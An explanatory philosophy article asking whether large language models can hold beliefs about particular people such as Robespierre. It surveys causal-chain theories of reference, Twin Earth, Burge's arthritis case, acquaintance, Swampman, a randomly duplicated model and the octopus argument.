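# Can a language model have beliefs about particular people and things it has no history with?

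## What does it mean to say that a model believes something about a particular thing?

"The model believes that Robespierre was executed in 1794" is an attitude report, a sentence that ascribes a mental state to someone or something. Here it ascribes a belief to a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Maximilien Robespierre, a leader of the French Revolution, was guillotined in July 1794, and a chatbot usually gives the right year when asked. Whether it thereby has a belief about him, as a historian does, is a hard question because many philosophers hold that a belief about a particular person requires some causal or historical connection to that person. A language model is connected to a person only through text at best, and in some cases it has no connection at all.

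The report "The model believes that Robespierre was executed in 1794" raises three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the word "Robespierre" in the model's output refers to the man or merely looks like his name. The second is whether the model has a belief and, if so, whether that belief is about Robespierre. The third is whether the report as a whole is true.

A word can refer to a particular thing even if whatever produced the word has no beliefs about that thing. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, imagine a page from a biography of Shakespeare flying into a malfunctioning photocopier, which accidentally copies it. The name "Shakespeare" on the copies still refers to the poet, because the marks trace back to marks the biographer made, but nobody supposes that the photocopier believes anything about Shakespeare.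 Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models’ Words Refer?*, similarly argue that a model's words may well refer, and leave aside whether the model itself refers to anything. Beliefs also may not require words. Lederman and Mahowald point out that rabbits and fish have beliefs on a wide range of philosophical views, though neither has names for anything.

A speaker can truly report a belief using a name that the believer would not use. Zhang and Davidson, in *Interpreting referential noun phrases in belief reports*, discuss the sentence "Julie believes Elizabeth's poem will win the competition". Suppose Julie has read the entries without seeing who wrote them, and she expects one to win that is in fact Elizabeth's. The report can still be true on what linguists call the *de re* reading, where "Elizabeth's poem" is the speaker's way of identifying the poem. It is false on the *de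 dicto* reading, where the phrase describes the poem as Julie herself thinks of it. So a speaker might truly say that a model believes something about Robespierre even if the model's output never contained his name.

The question about the believer also involves two separate doubts. Some people doubt that models have any beliefs at all. Jessica (2026), in *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, describes a talk on medical decisions by language models at which an audience member objected to the word "beliefs" in the speaker's phrase "reported beliefs". The speaker replied that it is not so clear what people's beliefs are, either. Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang have argued, on grounds of rationality, that language models do not think. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, reply that this argument fails, and that if models think at all, they probably do so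 by association, without reasoning. The other doubt is narrower. Someone could accept that a model believes that whales are mammals but deny that it believes anything about Robespierre, on the ground that nothing connects the model to him in the right way. Most of what follows concerns this narrower doubt.

### How a person can get into a model

What connects a model to anyone depends on how developers make it. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give a compact account. A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. During pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous body of text, often trillions of words from websites, books and articles, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the network predicts each next token better. A token is a word or a piece of a word.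 In symbols, the network learns to estimate

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁),

the probability of each possible next token given the ones before it. After "To be or not to", a well-trained network gives "be" a high probability.

A pretrained model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers therefore train it further, first on sample conversations and then on responses that people have ranked, so that it favours helpful, honest and harmless outputs. When a user types a message, called the prompt, the model computes a next token, adds it to the text and repeats. The prompt affects what the network computes but does not change its weights.

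So Robespierre can influence a model by several routes. People who wrote about him shaped the training text, which shaped the weights. In later training, people who know when he died may have ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière that this later stage matters a great deal, because it selects internal states for their contribution to factual accuracy and not only for predicting text. A user can also mention him in a prompt. Many current systems accept images or search the web, which adds further routes, but the philosophical debate has mostly considered text alone.

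The fact that a system was trained to predict tokens does not show that it can do nothing else, or that it cannot have beliefs. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the mistake of treating a system's training objective as a full description of what the system does. They are right that this is a mistake, but their point gives no positive reason to think that a model has beliefs about anyone.

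### The vocabulary

An attitude is a mental state directed at how things are or might be. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Sydney walks to the fridge because she thinks there is beer in it and she wants one. Her belief and her desire are both attitudes. The content of an attitude is what the person believes, wants or intends, so the content of Sydney's belief is that there is beer in the fridge. Her flatmate, who has promised to stop drinking, might fear that there is beer in the fridge, which is a different attitude with the same content.

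Reference is the relation between a name or concept and the particular thing it stands for. "Maria" on a class register refers to one student. Philosophers usually ask about single occurrences of a name, because the same letters can refer to different things in different places, or to nothing. Another school's register may list a different Maria, and letters in alphabet soup may spell the name by chance without referring to anyone.

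A singular belief is about a particular thing itself, while a descriptive belief is about whatever fits a certain description. Moldovan, in *Singular Thought*, contrasts a teacher who points at a student and believes that she is German with a teacher who believes that the first student to speak tomorrow, whoever that turns out to be, is German. The two beliefs differ even if the same student makes both of them true. *How Beliefs Find Their Objects (1979)* draws a similar contrast between beliefs that reach their objects purely through a description and beliefs that reach them through a causal connection. For example, believing of Robespierre that he died in 1794 is singular, while believing that whoever dominated the Committee of Public Safety died in 1794 is descriptive. A model that had only descriptive beliefs would have no singular beliefs about Robespierre, however many facts it got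 right.

The usual explanation of how someone today can have a singular belief about a man who died in 1794 is that a causal-historical chain connects them. This chain is the series of uses by which a name passes from speaker to speaker, starting from an occasion on which someone named the thing. Mandelkern and Linzen give the example of Luke, a logic student who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until he reads a single sentence saying that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. The sentence is false, since Kurt Gödel proved it. Luke then texts the claim to a friend. His one substantive belief about "Peano" fits Gödel, but his text states a falsehood about Peano rather than a truth about Gödel. The name reached Luke along a chain that leads back to Peano, and that seems to be enough to make the claim about Peano.

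Examples of this kind support externalism, the view that what a word or thought is about depends partly on facts outside the speaker or thinker. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* describes a case from the philosopher Tyler Burge. Bert tells his doctor that he has arthritis in his thigh, and the doctor corrects him, because arthritis affects only the joints. Ernie is physically identical to Bert but grew up among people who use "arthritis" for a disease of joints and muscles, so his doctor does not correct him when he says the same thing. If Burge is right, Bert has a false belief about arthritis and Ernie has no belief about arthritis, although nothing inside them differs. Internalists hold instead that the contents of the two men's beliefs depend only on what is inside them.

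The last term is the mental file, a store of information that a thinker treats as concerning one thing. Suppose you pass a woman on the stairs, later hear that the woman in the upstairs flat plays the cello, and conclude that they are the same person. You now keep both facts in one file, and if you learn that she is moving out, you will expect the music to stop. Some philosophers think that a singular belief just is a belief held by way of such a file. As Moldovan reports, Kent Bach objects that a thinker can also keep a file on the last emperor of China, known only by description, or on Bigfoot, who does not exist. Moldovan responds by distinguishing aiming at an object in thought from hitting it, a metaphor adapted from Tim Crane. A file may explain how a thinker aims at one thing, but it doesn't guarantee that there is anything to hit. The same caution will apply if researchers find something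 like a file inside a model.

### Four cases

A language model can be related to the things it writes about in quite different ways, and a conclusion about one kind of relation may not hold for another. It therefore helps to distinguish four cases.

In the **text case**, a model is connected to a person, such as Robespierre, only through human writing in its training data. The links are all present but indirect. Robespierre's contemporaries used his name, later writers took it over from them, their writing entered the training data, and the data shaped the weights. That path connects Robespierre to both his name and the model. The model has never perceived him, but neither has any living historian, so that cannot be what sets the model apart. A more likely difference is in what the model can intend. On Saul Kripke's classic account, as Millière and Buckner describe it, someone who picks up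 a name must intend to use it for the same person as the speaker who passed it on. It is unclear whether a model can form such an intention.

In the **prompt case**, a model first gets information about a person from a user's message. Lederman and Mahowald imagine telling a model that Lu is a professor of French history and then asking for a list of Lu's features. The model might answer that Lu does research, teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. Suppose Lu is the user's actual neighbour and appears nowhere in the training data. The link between Lu and the model is then rather short, since the user knows Lu and types Lu's name. But nothing links Lu to the model's weights, which reflect a great deal of writing about history professors and none about Lu. The link through the user also depends on the user's honesty. If the user had made Lu up, the prompt and everything the model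 computed from it could have been identical, but there would have been nobody for a belief to be about.

In the **coined-name case**, a model invents a new name and uses it for something. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to choose a real historical figure, make up a new name for that figure and state some facts. It produced "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, grew increasingly paranoid, and was arrested and executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. This is plausibly Robespierre, although much of the description also fits his ally Saint-Just. The training text connects the model to the man, but nothing connected the name to him until the model used it, because success at the task requires a name that no one in the training data had used for him.

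Lederman and Mahowald also describe a variant in which a model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names its parts and describes the picture using those names. The names again have no earlier history, and no text about the parts existed beforehand, so the training data cannot connect the model to those parts. There is still a causal link, but it runs from the model to the thing it has just made.

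In the imaginary **duplicate case**, a random process fills in the weights of a network, and by coincidence every number matches the corresponding number in a trained model. Nobody has trained this network, so no historian's writing has influenced it and no one has ranked its answers. When it runs, it outputs "Robespierre was executed in 1794". Neither the model nor the name it outputs has any link to Robespierre.

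Mandelkern and Linzen adapt a simpler coincidence from Hilary Putnam: ants at a picnic leave trails in the sand that happen to resemble an English sentence about Peano. They say the trails mean nothing. The duplicate is a harder case because, unlike the trails, it would answer questions exactly as its trained twin does. But according to Millière and Buckner, many theories of representation hold that an internal state can be mistaken about the world only if it has the function of tracking something, and a history of selection, such as evolution or learning, can confer that function. The duplicate lacks the history of learning that its trained twin has. A user could accidentally supply a history by typing "Robespierre" into the duplicate, because the user's word comes with its own chain back to Robespierre. The example would then be a version of the prompt case.

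### The main answers

One answer is that a model inherits its connection to Robespierre from the people who referred to him in the text it was trained on. Mandelkern and Linzen defend this view for a model's words, though they don't claim to have a decisive argument. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, uses Kripke's theory to argue for a similar view. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, objects that a term's history does not in general ground what it refers to.

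Another answer is that no link is needed. Moldovan cites David Kaplan's former view that a speaker can have a singular thought about the first child to be born in the next century just by introducing a name for that child, "Newman 1". If Kaplan was right, having no history with a thing does not by itself prevent a model from having beliefs about it. Interpretationism, the view that a system has attitudes if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it has them, can also support this answer.

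Sceptics answer that models lack such beliefs, whatever links they have to the people or things in question. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that even the words models produce have no meaning, and rejects the idea that deference to human speakers could take the place of intentions.

Some of the dispute may depend on how people use belief reports. Openshaw's *Singular Thoughts and De Re Attitude Reports*, which is not about language models, argues that philosophers have too readily given up the view that singular thought requires a connection to its object, because they relied on poorly motivated claims about how people talk about attitudes. If Openshaw is right, the fact that people readily say a model believes something about Robespierre is weak evidence that such a belief requires no connection to him.

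Some of these answers are compatible. Bibliotechnism, as Lederman and Mahowald call it, treats language models as cultural technologies, like libraries and printing presses. Its defenders can say both that "Robespierre" in a model's output refers to Robespierre, through the human writing that the output derives from, and that the model has no beliefs about him or anything else.

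## Must a belief about a thing have a history with that thing?

The usual argument for a history requirement starts with names and turns to beliefs only at the end. It rests on three thought experiments from the 1970s: Saul Kripke's story about Gödel and Schmidt, Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, and Tyler Burge's patient who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. All three compare people who have some history with the things they talk about, so the duplicate case, in which the thinker has no history at all, requires a further argument.

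### From names to beliefs

Kripke argued against descriptivism, the view that a name refers to whoever fits a description that the speaker associates with it. On this view, as Dayley explains in *By Gödel I Do Not Mean Schmidt*, someone who writes "Gödel was a mathematician" means that whoever proved incompleteness was a mathematician. Kripke imagines that an obscure man named Schmidt found the proof, and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript and took the credit. A speaker in this scenario might have heard only one thing about Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic.

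1. If descriptivism is true, this speaker's word "Gödel" refers to whoever proved the theorem.
2. In the story, Schmidt proved it.
3. So if descriptivism is true, the speaker's "Gödel" refers to Schmidt, and the speaker says something true with "Gödel proved the theorem".
4. But the speaker is talking about Gödel and says something false about him.
5. So descriptivism is false.

If step 4 is right, the name refers to Gödel even though the description fits Schmidt instead. The argument leaves open what connects the name to Gödel. Kripke's chain of uses, in which each speaker intends to keep the reference of the last, is a separate proposal. The argument is also about a name's reference, not about belief. Geirsson, in *Reclaiming Russellian Singular Thoughts*, accepts that a chain of uses fixes what a name refers to, but doubts that receiving a name gives anyone more than a descriptive thought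 such as "the person I heard about from so-and-so". Finally, step 4 is a judgement about an imaginary case, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that experimental philosophers who tested thought experiments of this sort got conflicting intuitions.

Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, made a related point about words for kinds of stuff. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, exactly like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps has a different composition from H₂O, which he called XYZ. In 1750 no chemist on either planet could have told the liquids apart. Putnam held that an English speaker on Earth still used "water" for H₂O, while her exact counterpart on Twin Earth used it for XYZ. Since the two women are alike inside, what is inside a speaker does not determine what her words apply to. Putnam argued that "water" applies to whatever is the same liquid as the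 stuff around here that people call "water", and that stuff differs between the planets.

According to lecture notes from the University of Washington, Putnam's argument depends on the intuition that XYZ is not water. Eddy Zemach replied that before modern chemistry nobody could have singled out H₂O in particular by pointing. Someone who agrees with him can say that both women used "water" for both liquids. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides *externalism* (2011), Putnam also concluded only that the meanings of words are not "in the head", and did not extend this to thoughts.

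Burge and Colin McGinn soon concluded that the twins' beliefs differ too. If the woman on Earth sincerely says "Water is good to drink", she expresses a belief about water, and her counterpart, who has never come across water, does not share it. According to *Foundations of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Burge holds that Putnam made it sound as though only the outside world distinguishes the twins, when their thoughts also differ.

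The argument about Bert and Ernie comes from Burge's *Individualism and the mental* (1979), where they are a single patient in two situations. In the first, the patient mistakenly believes he has arthritis in his thigh, but he also has many ordinary true beliefs about arthritis, for example that he has had it for years and that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles. In the second, Burge keeps the patient's whole physical history the same, including his sensations and the words he hears, and changes only how the people around him use "arthritis". Burge interprets this second situation as one where the patient lacks the belief that he has arthritis in his thigh, though he would say the same words, because no word he knows there means arthritis and it is hard to see how he could have picked up the notion. On this interpretation, the contents of his beliefs differ between the two situations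 because other people use the word differently.

Critics deny the last step. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kent Bach, Tim Crane and Gabriel Segal reply that the patient's odd inferences show he has some notion other than arthritis, and that he has this same notion in both situations. Donald Davidson objects from his own experience in an essay collected in his *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001), where he admits that he used to think only inflammations caused by calcium deposits counted as arthritis. Suppose he and his better-informed friend Arthur both say "Carl has arthritis". Someone passing this on to a distant doctor trying to make a diagnosis would add that Davidson has a peculiar idea of the disease. Davidson concludes that the plain report, on which he and Arthur believe the same thing, was not quite right. He concedes that Burge can answer that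 a report can be misleading but still literally true. That seems to leave the matter undecided, because both sides rely on how people report beliefs, and people report them loosely.

Even if Burge is right, his argument supports a requirement that is fairly easy to meet. The patient gets his notion of arthritis from other people, and Burge allows that the patient may have picked up the word from casual conversation or reading. The argument is also about a kind of disease rather than a particular person, so to get a requirement on beliefs about Robespierre, one has to combine Burge's step from words to beliefs with Kripke's point about names of individuals.

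The twins, and Burge's patient in his two situations, have different surroundings, which is supposed to explain why their thoughts differ. But each also learned words in those same surroundings, so the examples do not show whether past or present surroundings matter. In *On Swampkinds*, Ruth Millikan separates the two by imagining that someone secretly moves Putnam to Twin Earth, where he takes his counterpart's place. His history then connects his thoughts of "my wife" to a woman on Earth, while his present habits of recognition pick out her counterpart on Twin Earth. A defender of the history requirement must show that the past determines whom he is thinking about in cases like this, and the original Twin Earth example does not show that.

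### Contact and selection

A history with something can take two forms. One is contact, in which the thing has affected the thinker, perhaps through other people. The other is selection, in which evolution or learning has preserved an inner state because of what that state did in the past.

Contact with a person can determine whom a photograph is of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives Dennis Stampe's example of identical twins, Judy and Trudy. A photograph that looks equally like both twins is of Judy if she was the one in front of the camera. Causal theories of content extend this idea to thoughts. On these theories, roughly, an inner state is about dogs if dogs cause it.

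A fox in bad light can cause the same inner state as a dog. If the state were about everything that can cause it, it would mean "dog or fox", and someone who took a fox for a dog would not be mistaken. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. One remedy is to count only causes that operate in normal conditions, such as good light and a reasonable distance. But even in good light, the dog causes the state by way of an image on the retina, so something else must explain why the state is about the dog and not the image.

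Another remedy appeals to selection. Suppose an animal has a state because earlier states of that type responded to dogs, and responding to dogs was useful. Then the state's function is to indicate dogs, and a fox that triggers it causes an error. Fred Dretske combined this idea with a theory of information, and Millikan built her account of content around it. Some theories of this sort appeal to functions that come from natural selection, and others to functions that an individual acquires in its lifetime. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no generally accepted way to separate the causes that fix content from the other causes.

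Either kind of history can occur without the other. A chick that crouches under its first hawk may owe the response to generations of ancestors that met hawks. A tourist who glimpses a stranger in a crowd has had contact with her, but neither evolution nor learning has given him a state whose function is to track that woman. Natural selection cannot have prepared anyone for Robespierre in particular. At most it can produce a general ability to keep track of individuals, so something else has to determine which individual a singular belief is about.

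Millikan therefore requires both a personal and an evolutionary history. A person's own history with things determines what their thoughts refer to, and the evolutionary history of their cognitive equipment determines how that personal history fixes reference. Her requirement is more demanding than any in Kripke, Putnam or Burge, who assume in their examples that the speakers are ordinary human beings.

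### How close must the contact be?

Acquaintance is the traditional name for the link that lets someone think of a thing directly and not just as whatever fits a description. Bertrand Russell introduced the contrast, and he later made his standard for acquaintance much stricter. Geirsson points out that in 1903 Russell thought he was acquainted with ordinary people, such as a man named Smith, but not with Smith's wife, whom he knew only as the person married to Smith. By 1912 he thought he was acquainted only with the appearances Smith produced in him, not with Smith himself.

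Most philosophers who now require acquaintance require less than the later Russell did. Moldovan reports that Gareth Evans held that a person must know which object she is thinking of. For thoughts such as "this is my cat", Evans also required a continuing informational link that allows the thinker to keep track of the cat. Without that link, she has only what he called a mock thought, which seems to have content but has none. François Recanati accepts a chain of uses of a name as a sufficient link. He also holds that a person can think about an object without a link if she correctly expects to get one.

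Geirsson wants to raise the standard again, though not as high as it was in 1912. He thinks a singular thought requires perceiving the thing and consciously attending to it. If Bach tells Geirsson that Bach's new neighbour Travis has just retired, Geirsson can talk about Travis but can think of him only as "Bach's newly retired neighbour". By this standard no living historian has a singular belief about Robespierre, so a model in the text case would be no worse off than the historians it learned from.

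Others reject the requirement. Moldovan calls every view without an acquaintance condition "liberal", a label he takes from John Hawthorne and David Manley, who favour that side. The simplest liberal view, which David Kaplan once held, is semantic instrumentalism, on which anyone can have a singular thought about whatever uniquely fits a description just by giving the thing a name. Robin Jeshion thinks this makes singular thought too easy. On her account, which Sawyer examines in *Cognitivism* (2012), a singular thought is one a person thinks through a mental file, and the mind opens a file only on something that matters to the person's plans, projects, feelings or motives. Her account doesn't require any link to the thing, or even that the thing exist.

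Jeshion uses conversation to argue against the view that singular thought about someone ultimately depends on perceiving him. A speaker can pass on a name but not her perception. If hearing the name is still enough for the listener to have a singular thought about the person, acquaintance does not seem to be what made the thought possible. This works against theories that require each thinker to have perceived the person. But Recanati can reply that the chain of communication that carries the name itself links the listener to the person, and Geirsson can deny that the listener has a singular thought at all.

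Four names test these positions, and they raise problems for both sides. In the 1840s the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier inferred from irregularities in Uranus's orbit that there was another planet, Neptune, which observers found in 1846. He later explained irregularities in Mercury's orbit the same way, by positing a planet called Vulcan. Vulcan does not exist, though astronomers spent about fifty years on the question. Evans introduced "Julius" as a name for whoever invented the zip, and Kaplan introduced "Newman 1" for the first person born in the twenty-second century.

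Philosophers disagree about whether Le Verrier had singular beliefs about Neptune before anyone had identified the planet in the sky. Keith Donnellan would say he didn't, because he thought that fixing a name's reference by description does not put anyone in the right relation to the thing named. Recanati says Le Verrier did have such beliefs, because the name refers and, according to Recanati, Le Verrier later perceived the planet. Semantic instrumentalists also say he had them, and Jeshion's condition for singular belief seems to be met, since the planet mattered a good deal to Le Verrier's work. Recanati's reason is odd, because if Le Verrier had died the week before the discovery, his claim to a singular belief would have been weaker even though his earlier thinking would have been the same.

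**Vulcan.** Jeshion still says that Le Verrier had a singular thought about Vulcan, and Crane and Mark Sainsbury agree with her that a singular thought can lack an object. Recanati says that Le Verrier had a mental file but no successful singular thought. This disagreement is partly about words. Sawyer proposes to separate thoughts of singular form, which work in the mind the way a thought about a particular thing does, from successful singular thoughts, which also have an object. Le Verrier's belief about Vulcan had singular form but no object. In the sense that matters for Robespierre, a belief about a particular thing has to be successful, so having one of Jeshion's files cannot be sufficient for it.

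Le Verrier used much the same method to predict Neptune and Vulcan, but only Neptune existed. Together, the two cases show that a thinker cannot tell by introspection whether a belief is about anything. This supports a requirement that the thing exist. It does not yet support a requirement of contact, because the cases differ in both respects. Unlike Vulcan, Neptune existed and had pulled on Uranus.

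Julius and Newman 1 are the better test of whether a belief requires contact with its object. "Julius" is Evans's name for the inventor of the zip, who did exist, and "Newman 1" is Kaplan's name for the first person born in the next century, who presumably will. Most philosophers nonetheless find it hard to accept that Evans or Kaplan could form singular beliefs about those people just by making up names, so semantic instrumentalism, which says they could, has few defenders. Jeshion explains this by saying that the inventor and the baby did not matter to anyone's plans. Sawyer objects that mattering comes in degrees, whereas a mind either opens a file on someone or does not. Also, a historian of clothing who became obsessed with the unknown inventor would satisfy Jeshion's condition, but it isn't clear why obsession should turn a descriptive belief into a singular one.

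Sawyer's own solution extends acquaintance to traces. Someone who sees footprints on a beach can have a singular thought about whoever left them, and Le Verrier could have one about Neptune because of its effects on Uranus. She requires that the thing exist and that the thinker perceive the trace. She denies that Julius qualifies, since Evans did not introduce the name on the basis of any trace. But a zip is surely a trace of its inventor in some sense, and Evans had presumably seen one. Sawyer presents her two conditions only as necessary, so she could add another to exclude zips, but without it the line between a footprint and a zip looks arbitrary. Newman 1 is easier for her, because a person who does not exist yet has left no traces.

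Acquaintance theorists have an advantage in explaining why a file labelled "Neptune" is about Neptune and not a similar planet elsewhere, a question liberals often don't address. A causal link to Neptune could explain it. Sawyer notes that it is unclear how Jeshion would explain it. Semantic instrumentalists answer that the description picks out the planet, but that answer requires a description that fits exactly one thing.

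### Swampman

Davidson's best-known example is a creature with no past. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It reduces his body to its elements and, by pure coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him, made of different molecules. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, seems to recognise Davidson's friends and returns their greetings in what sounds like English. It moves into his house and seems to write articles on philosophy, and nobody notices a difference.

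Davidson denies that Swampman recognises the friends, because "it can't recognize anything, since it never cognized anything in the first place". He says Swampman can't remember the house either. Swampman also doesn't mean what Davidson meant by the sound "house", because Swampman did not learn it in a setting that would give it that meaning, or any meaning. Davidson concludes that Swampman has no thoughts.

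Davidson uses a comparison with sunburn to answer the objection that two physically identical beings could not differ in this way. Sunburn is a condition of the skin, but it counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it. Skin in an indistinguishable state from another cause would not be sunburned. Similarly, he thinks, a belief can be a state of the body even though its identity depends partly on what caused it. The comparison shows that the view is coherent, but it remains in dispute whether belief is like sunburn or more like redness, which skin can have from any cause.

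Davidson has a reason for his view that does not depend on the Swampman example. If someone holds a sentence true when and only when she sees the moon, the sentence probably means something like "There's the moon". He thinks all thought and language must ultimately rest on causal connections of this kind, even though a particular person can learn the word "moon" without ever seeing it. But Swampman would also say "There's the moon" when and only when the moon came out. An interpreter would translate the sentence the same way for him as for Davidson, because the evidence does not distinguish the two. Davidson therefore needs the extra claim that past encounters must have produced the habit.

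#### Accepting the verdict

Millikan agrees that Swampman has no thoughts, and she tries to supply the missing argument. She argues that his dispositions cannot make his "wife" thoughts about Davidson's wife. He is disposed to have them in her presence, but he will sometimes also have them in the presence of her sister Elise, when he mistakes one for the other in the garden. His actual responses are therefore a poor guide, and anyone who appeals to his dispositions has to consider how he would respond in other possible situations. Some of these have to be excluded, such as those where he meets a perfect lookalike from Australia, or where mechanical rabbits at Disneyland set off his "rabbit" thoughts. Excluding them requires saying that they are not normal conditions for him. Millikan argues that what is normal for an ordinary person depends on the history of the species and on what the person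 has learned, and Swampman has no such history and has learned nothing.

She also argues that his brain has no function. Its parts have not evolved to do anything, so no use of them is correct or incorrect. If his brain would make good soup for a cannibal, she says, making soup is as much its function as thinking is. Since beliefs can be true or false only if there are correct and incorrect uses, he has no true or false beliefs.

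The argument about dispositions is the stronger of the two for singular beliefs, but it is not a proof. Millikan says she is putting the burden of proof on her opponents. She shows that several ways of limiting the relevant situations fail, but someone may still find one that works.

#### Rejecting the verdict

Other philosophers treat the same case as a refutation:

1. If content requires a history, Swampman has no contentful thoughts.
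2. Swampman has contentful thoughts.
3. So content does not require a history.

Davidson and Millikan accept the first premise and deny the second. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* calls those who accept the second premise "Swampman intuitionists", and tries to reconcile their view with theories on which content depends on function. The second premise is attractive because Swampman would wince, argue, plan his week and correct the proofs of his articles, which makes it hard to deny that something is going on in his mind.

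Still, the intuition may be weak evidence. Millikan notes that every ordinary thinker has the right ancestry, the right past and the right inner wiring. Nobody has ever had to decide which of these the word "thought" depends on, so ordinary usage may have no settled answer for a case where only some of them are present. Millikan believes there are other grounds for an answer, but an intuitionist who relies on usage alone has to answer this worry.

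More importantly, even if the refutation shows that Swampman thinks, it doesn't show that he has beliefs about particular people. He might have pains, believe that seven is prime and believe that something in front of him is red, without having any beliefs about Davidson's wife. Suppose that a Twin Davidson lived on Twin Earth with a wife who looked and behaved exactly like Davidson's. Swampman would be as perfect a replica of Twin Davidson as of Davidson, so nothing inside him would make his beliefs about "his wife" refer to one woman rather than the other. If they are about the woman on Earth, that must be because of where he is or what he goes on to do. One can therefore accept that Swampman thinks and still hold that, in his first moments, he has no beliefs about the particular people Davidson knew.

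#### What Swampman could acquire later

Davidson says in a footnote that an object created by accident or artifice may be able to think, and that Swampman "simply needs time in which to acquire a causal history".

He would acquire some of this history quickly. When a friend of Davidson's waves to him across the street, light from her reaches his eyes, which puts him in contact with her. On a theory that requires only contact, he could now believe of her that she is waving. If she then mentions Robespierre, her use of the name connects him to a man neither of them has met.

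It is less clear what happens to the information he started with. Swampman has something like a file on this friend, containing apparent memories of her dinners with Davidson, and he will add the wave to it. At some point the file presumably comes to be about her. Sawyer discusses a similar change in a man who names a cake-delivery business, "Dessert Sensations", before it exists. She thinks his file may come to be about the business later, without having been about it all along. If Swampman's file changes in the same way, he could come to have beliefs about dinners he never attended, and some of them would be true of the friend by luck.

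Swampman's states would take longer to acquire functions, because a state has a function only if its past successes explain why it persists. Learning could supply those successes within his lifetime, but he can never acquire an evolutionary past, so on Millikan's account he would never have beliefs.

### The duplicate at its first output

The duplicate, whose weights match a trained model's by chance, is the closest thing to Swampman among language models. Theories differ on whether it has a singular belief about Robespierre when it outputs "Robespierre was executed in 1794". The table is based on the assumption, made for the sake of argument, that the trained model has such beliefs under every theory that allows them.

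| Account | At the first output | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of names (Kripke, Recanati) | No | Yes, once a user passes on the name |
| Davidson | No | Possibly, after enough interaction with the world |
| Evans | No | Only if it comes to know which person Robespierre was |
| Functions from learning | No | Possibly, after further training |
| Millikan | No | No, since it lacks an evolutionary past |
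| Geirsson | No | No, since nobody can now perceive Robespierre |
| Jeshion | At most a thought of singular form | The same, unless she adds an account of what files are about |
| Semantic instrumentalism | Yes, if it can name him by a description that fits only him | Yes, on the same condition |
| Swampman intuitionism | It may have thoughts, but perhaps none about Robespierre | Depends on what else the intuitionist accepts |
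| Interpretationism | Yes, if behaviour alone settles the matter | Yes, on the same condition |

Semantic instrumentalism permits fewer beliefs about particular things than it seems to. The duplicate would have to pick out Robespierre by description, and the obvious descriptions mention other particular things it has no history with, such as France or the Committee of Public Safety. A description in purely general terms would avoid this problem, if one fits Robespierre and nobody else. But if Putnam and Burge are right, the content of some general words also depends on a history.

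Jeshion's condition raises a different difficulty. She requires that Robespierre matter to the thinker's plans, feelings or motives, and someone who doubts that a language model has any of these will doubt that it can open a file in her sense. This applies just as much to the trained twin, because the doubt doesn't depend on the model's past.

Davidson's entry is the most uncertain. He allows that a person can learn the word "moon" from other people, but he thinks thought must be founded on direct encounters with things. A duplicate that receives only typed messages never directly encounters anything they describe. The users' encounters might serve as the foundation, or the duplicate might need a camera. Davidson's remarks about Swampman do not settle which, because Swampman has eyes from the start.

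Swampman and the duplicate could also acquire links in different ways. Swampman's brain changes when he meets someone, so he can keep the link afterwards. The duplicate's weights stay the same when a user types "Robespierre", and a new conversation begins without the word. On a theory that requires only a chain of names, the duplicate might therefore gain a belief about Robespierre during a conversation and lose it when the conversation ends, unless its makers stored the conversation or trained the network further.

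## Do the names in a model's output refer to anything?

We can ask whether "Robespierre" in a chatbot's answer refers to Robespierre without deciding whether the chatbot has beliefs, since a photocopy can name someone even though the photocopier believes nothing.

### The octopus

The best-known argument for a sceptical answer concerns an octopus. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020), as Koch retells their story, imagined a superintelligent octopus that learns English by eavesdropping on people on land. Suppose it learns to imitate their use of "coconut" perfectly. Bender and Koller hold that it still does not know what "coconut" means, because it has never been on land and cannot connect talk of coconuts with coconuts. They think a language model trained only on text is in the same position:

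1. To know what a word means, a learner must be able to connect utterances containing it to the world.
2. Training on text gives a learner only the forms of words and facts about which forms occur near which.
3. Facts about forms do not supply the connection.
4. So a system trained only on text does not learn what words mean.

This conclusion is about what a system can learn. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that a word might refer to something even if the system that produces the word has not learned what it refers to. A sceptic who wants to draw a conclusion about reference from the octopus example has to add that a name refers only if its user can connect it to the thing named. This premise has some appeal, because a model trained on text has never tasted an apple and cannot sort apples from oranges, so we might wonder how its word "apple" could be a word for apples.

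But the added premise seems to be false of people. Luke, the logic student who has read one false sentence about Peano, cannot tell Peano from Gödel, and his text message is still about Peano. Luke may be able to infer at least one truth that sets Peano apart, that Peano's contemporaries called him "Peano", but Mandelkern and Linzen argue that his message would be about Peano even if this were false. If contemporaries had called both men "Georg Kreisel", and people had introduced the names "Peano" and "Gödel" only later, Luke's inference would be false, but his message would still be about Peano. The only true beliefs about Peano that Luke is sure to have are trivial, such as that Peano is the person people call "Peano".

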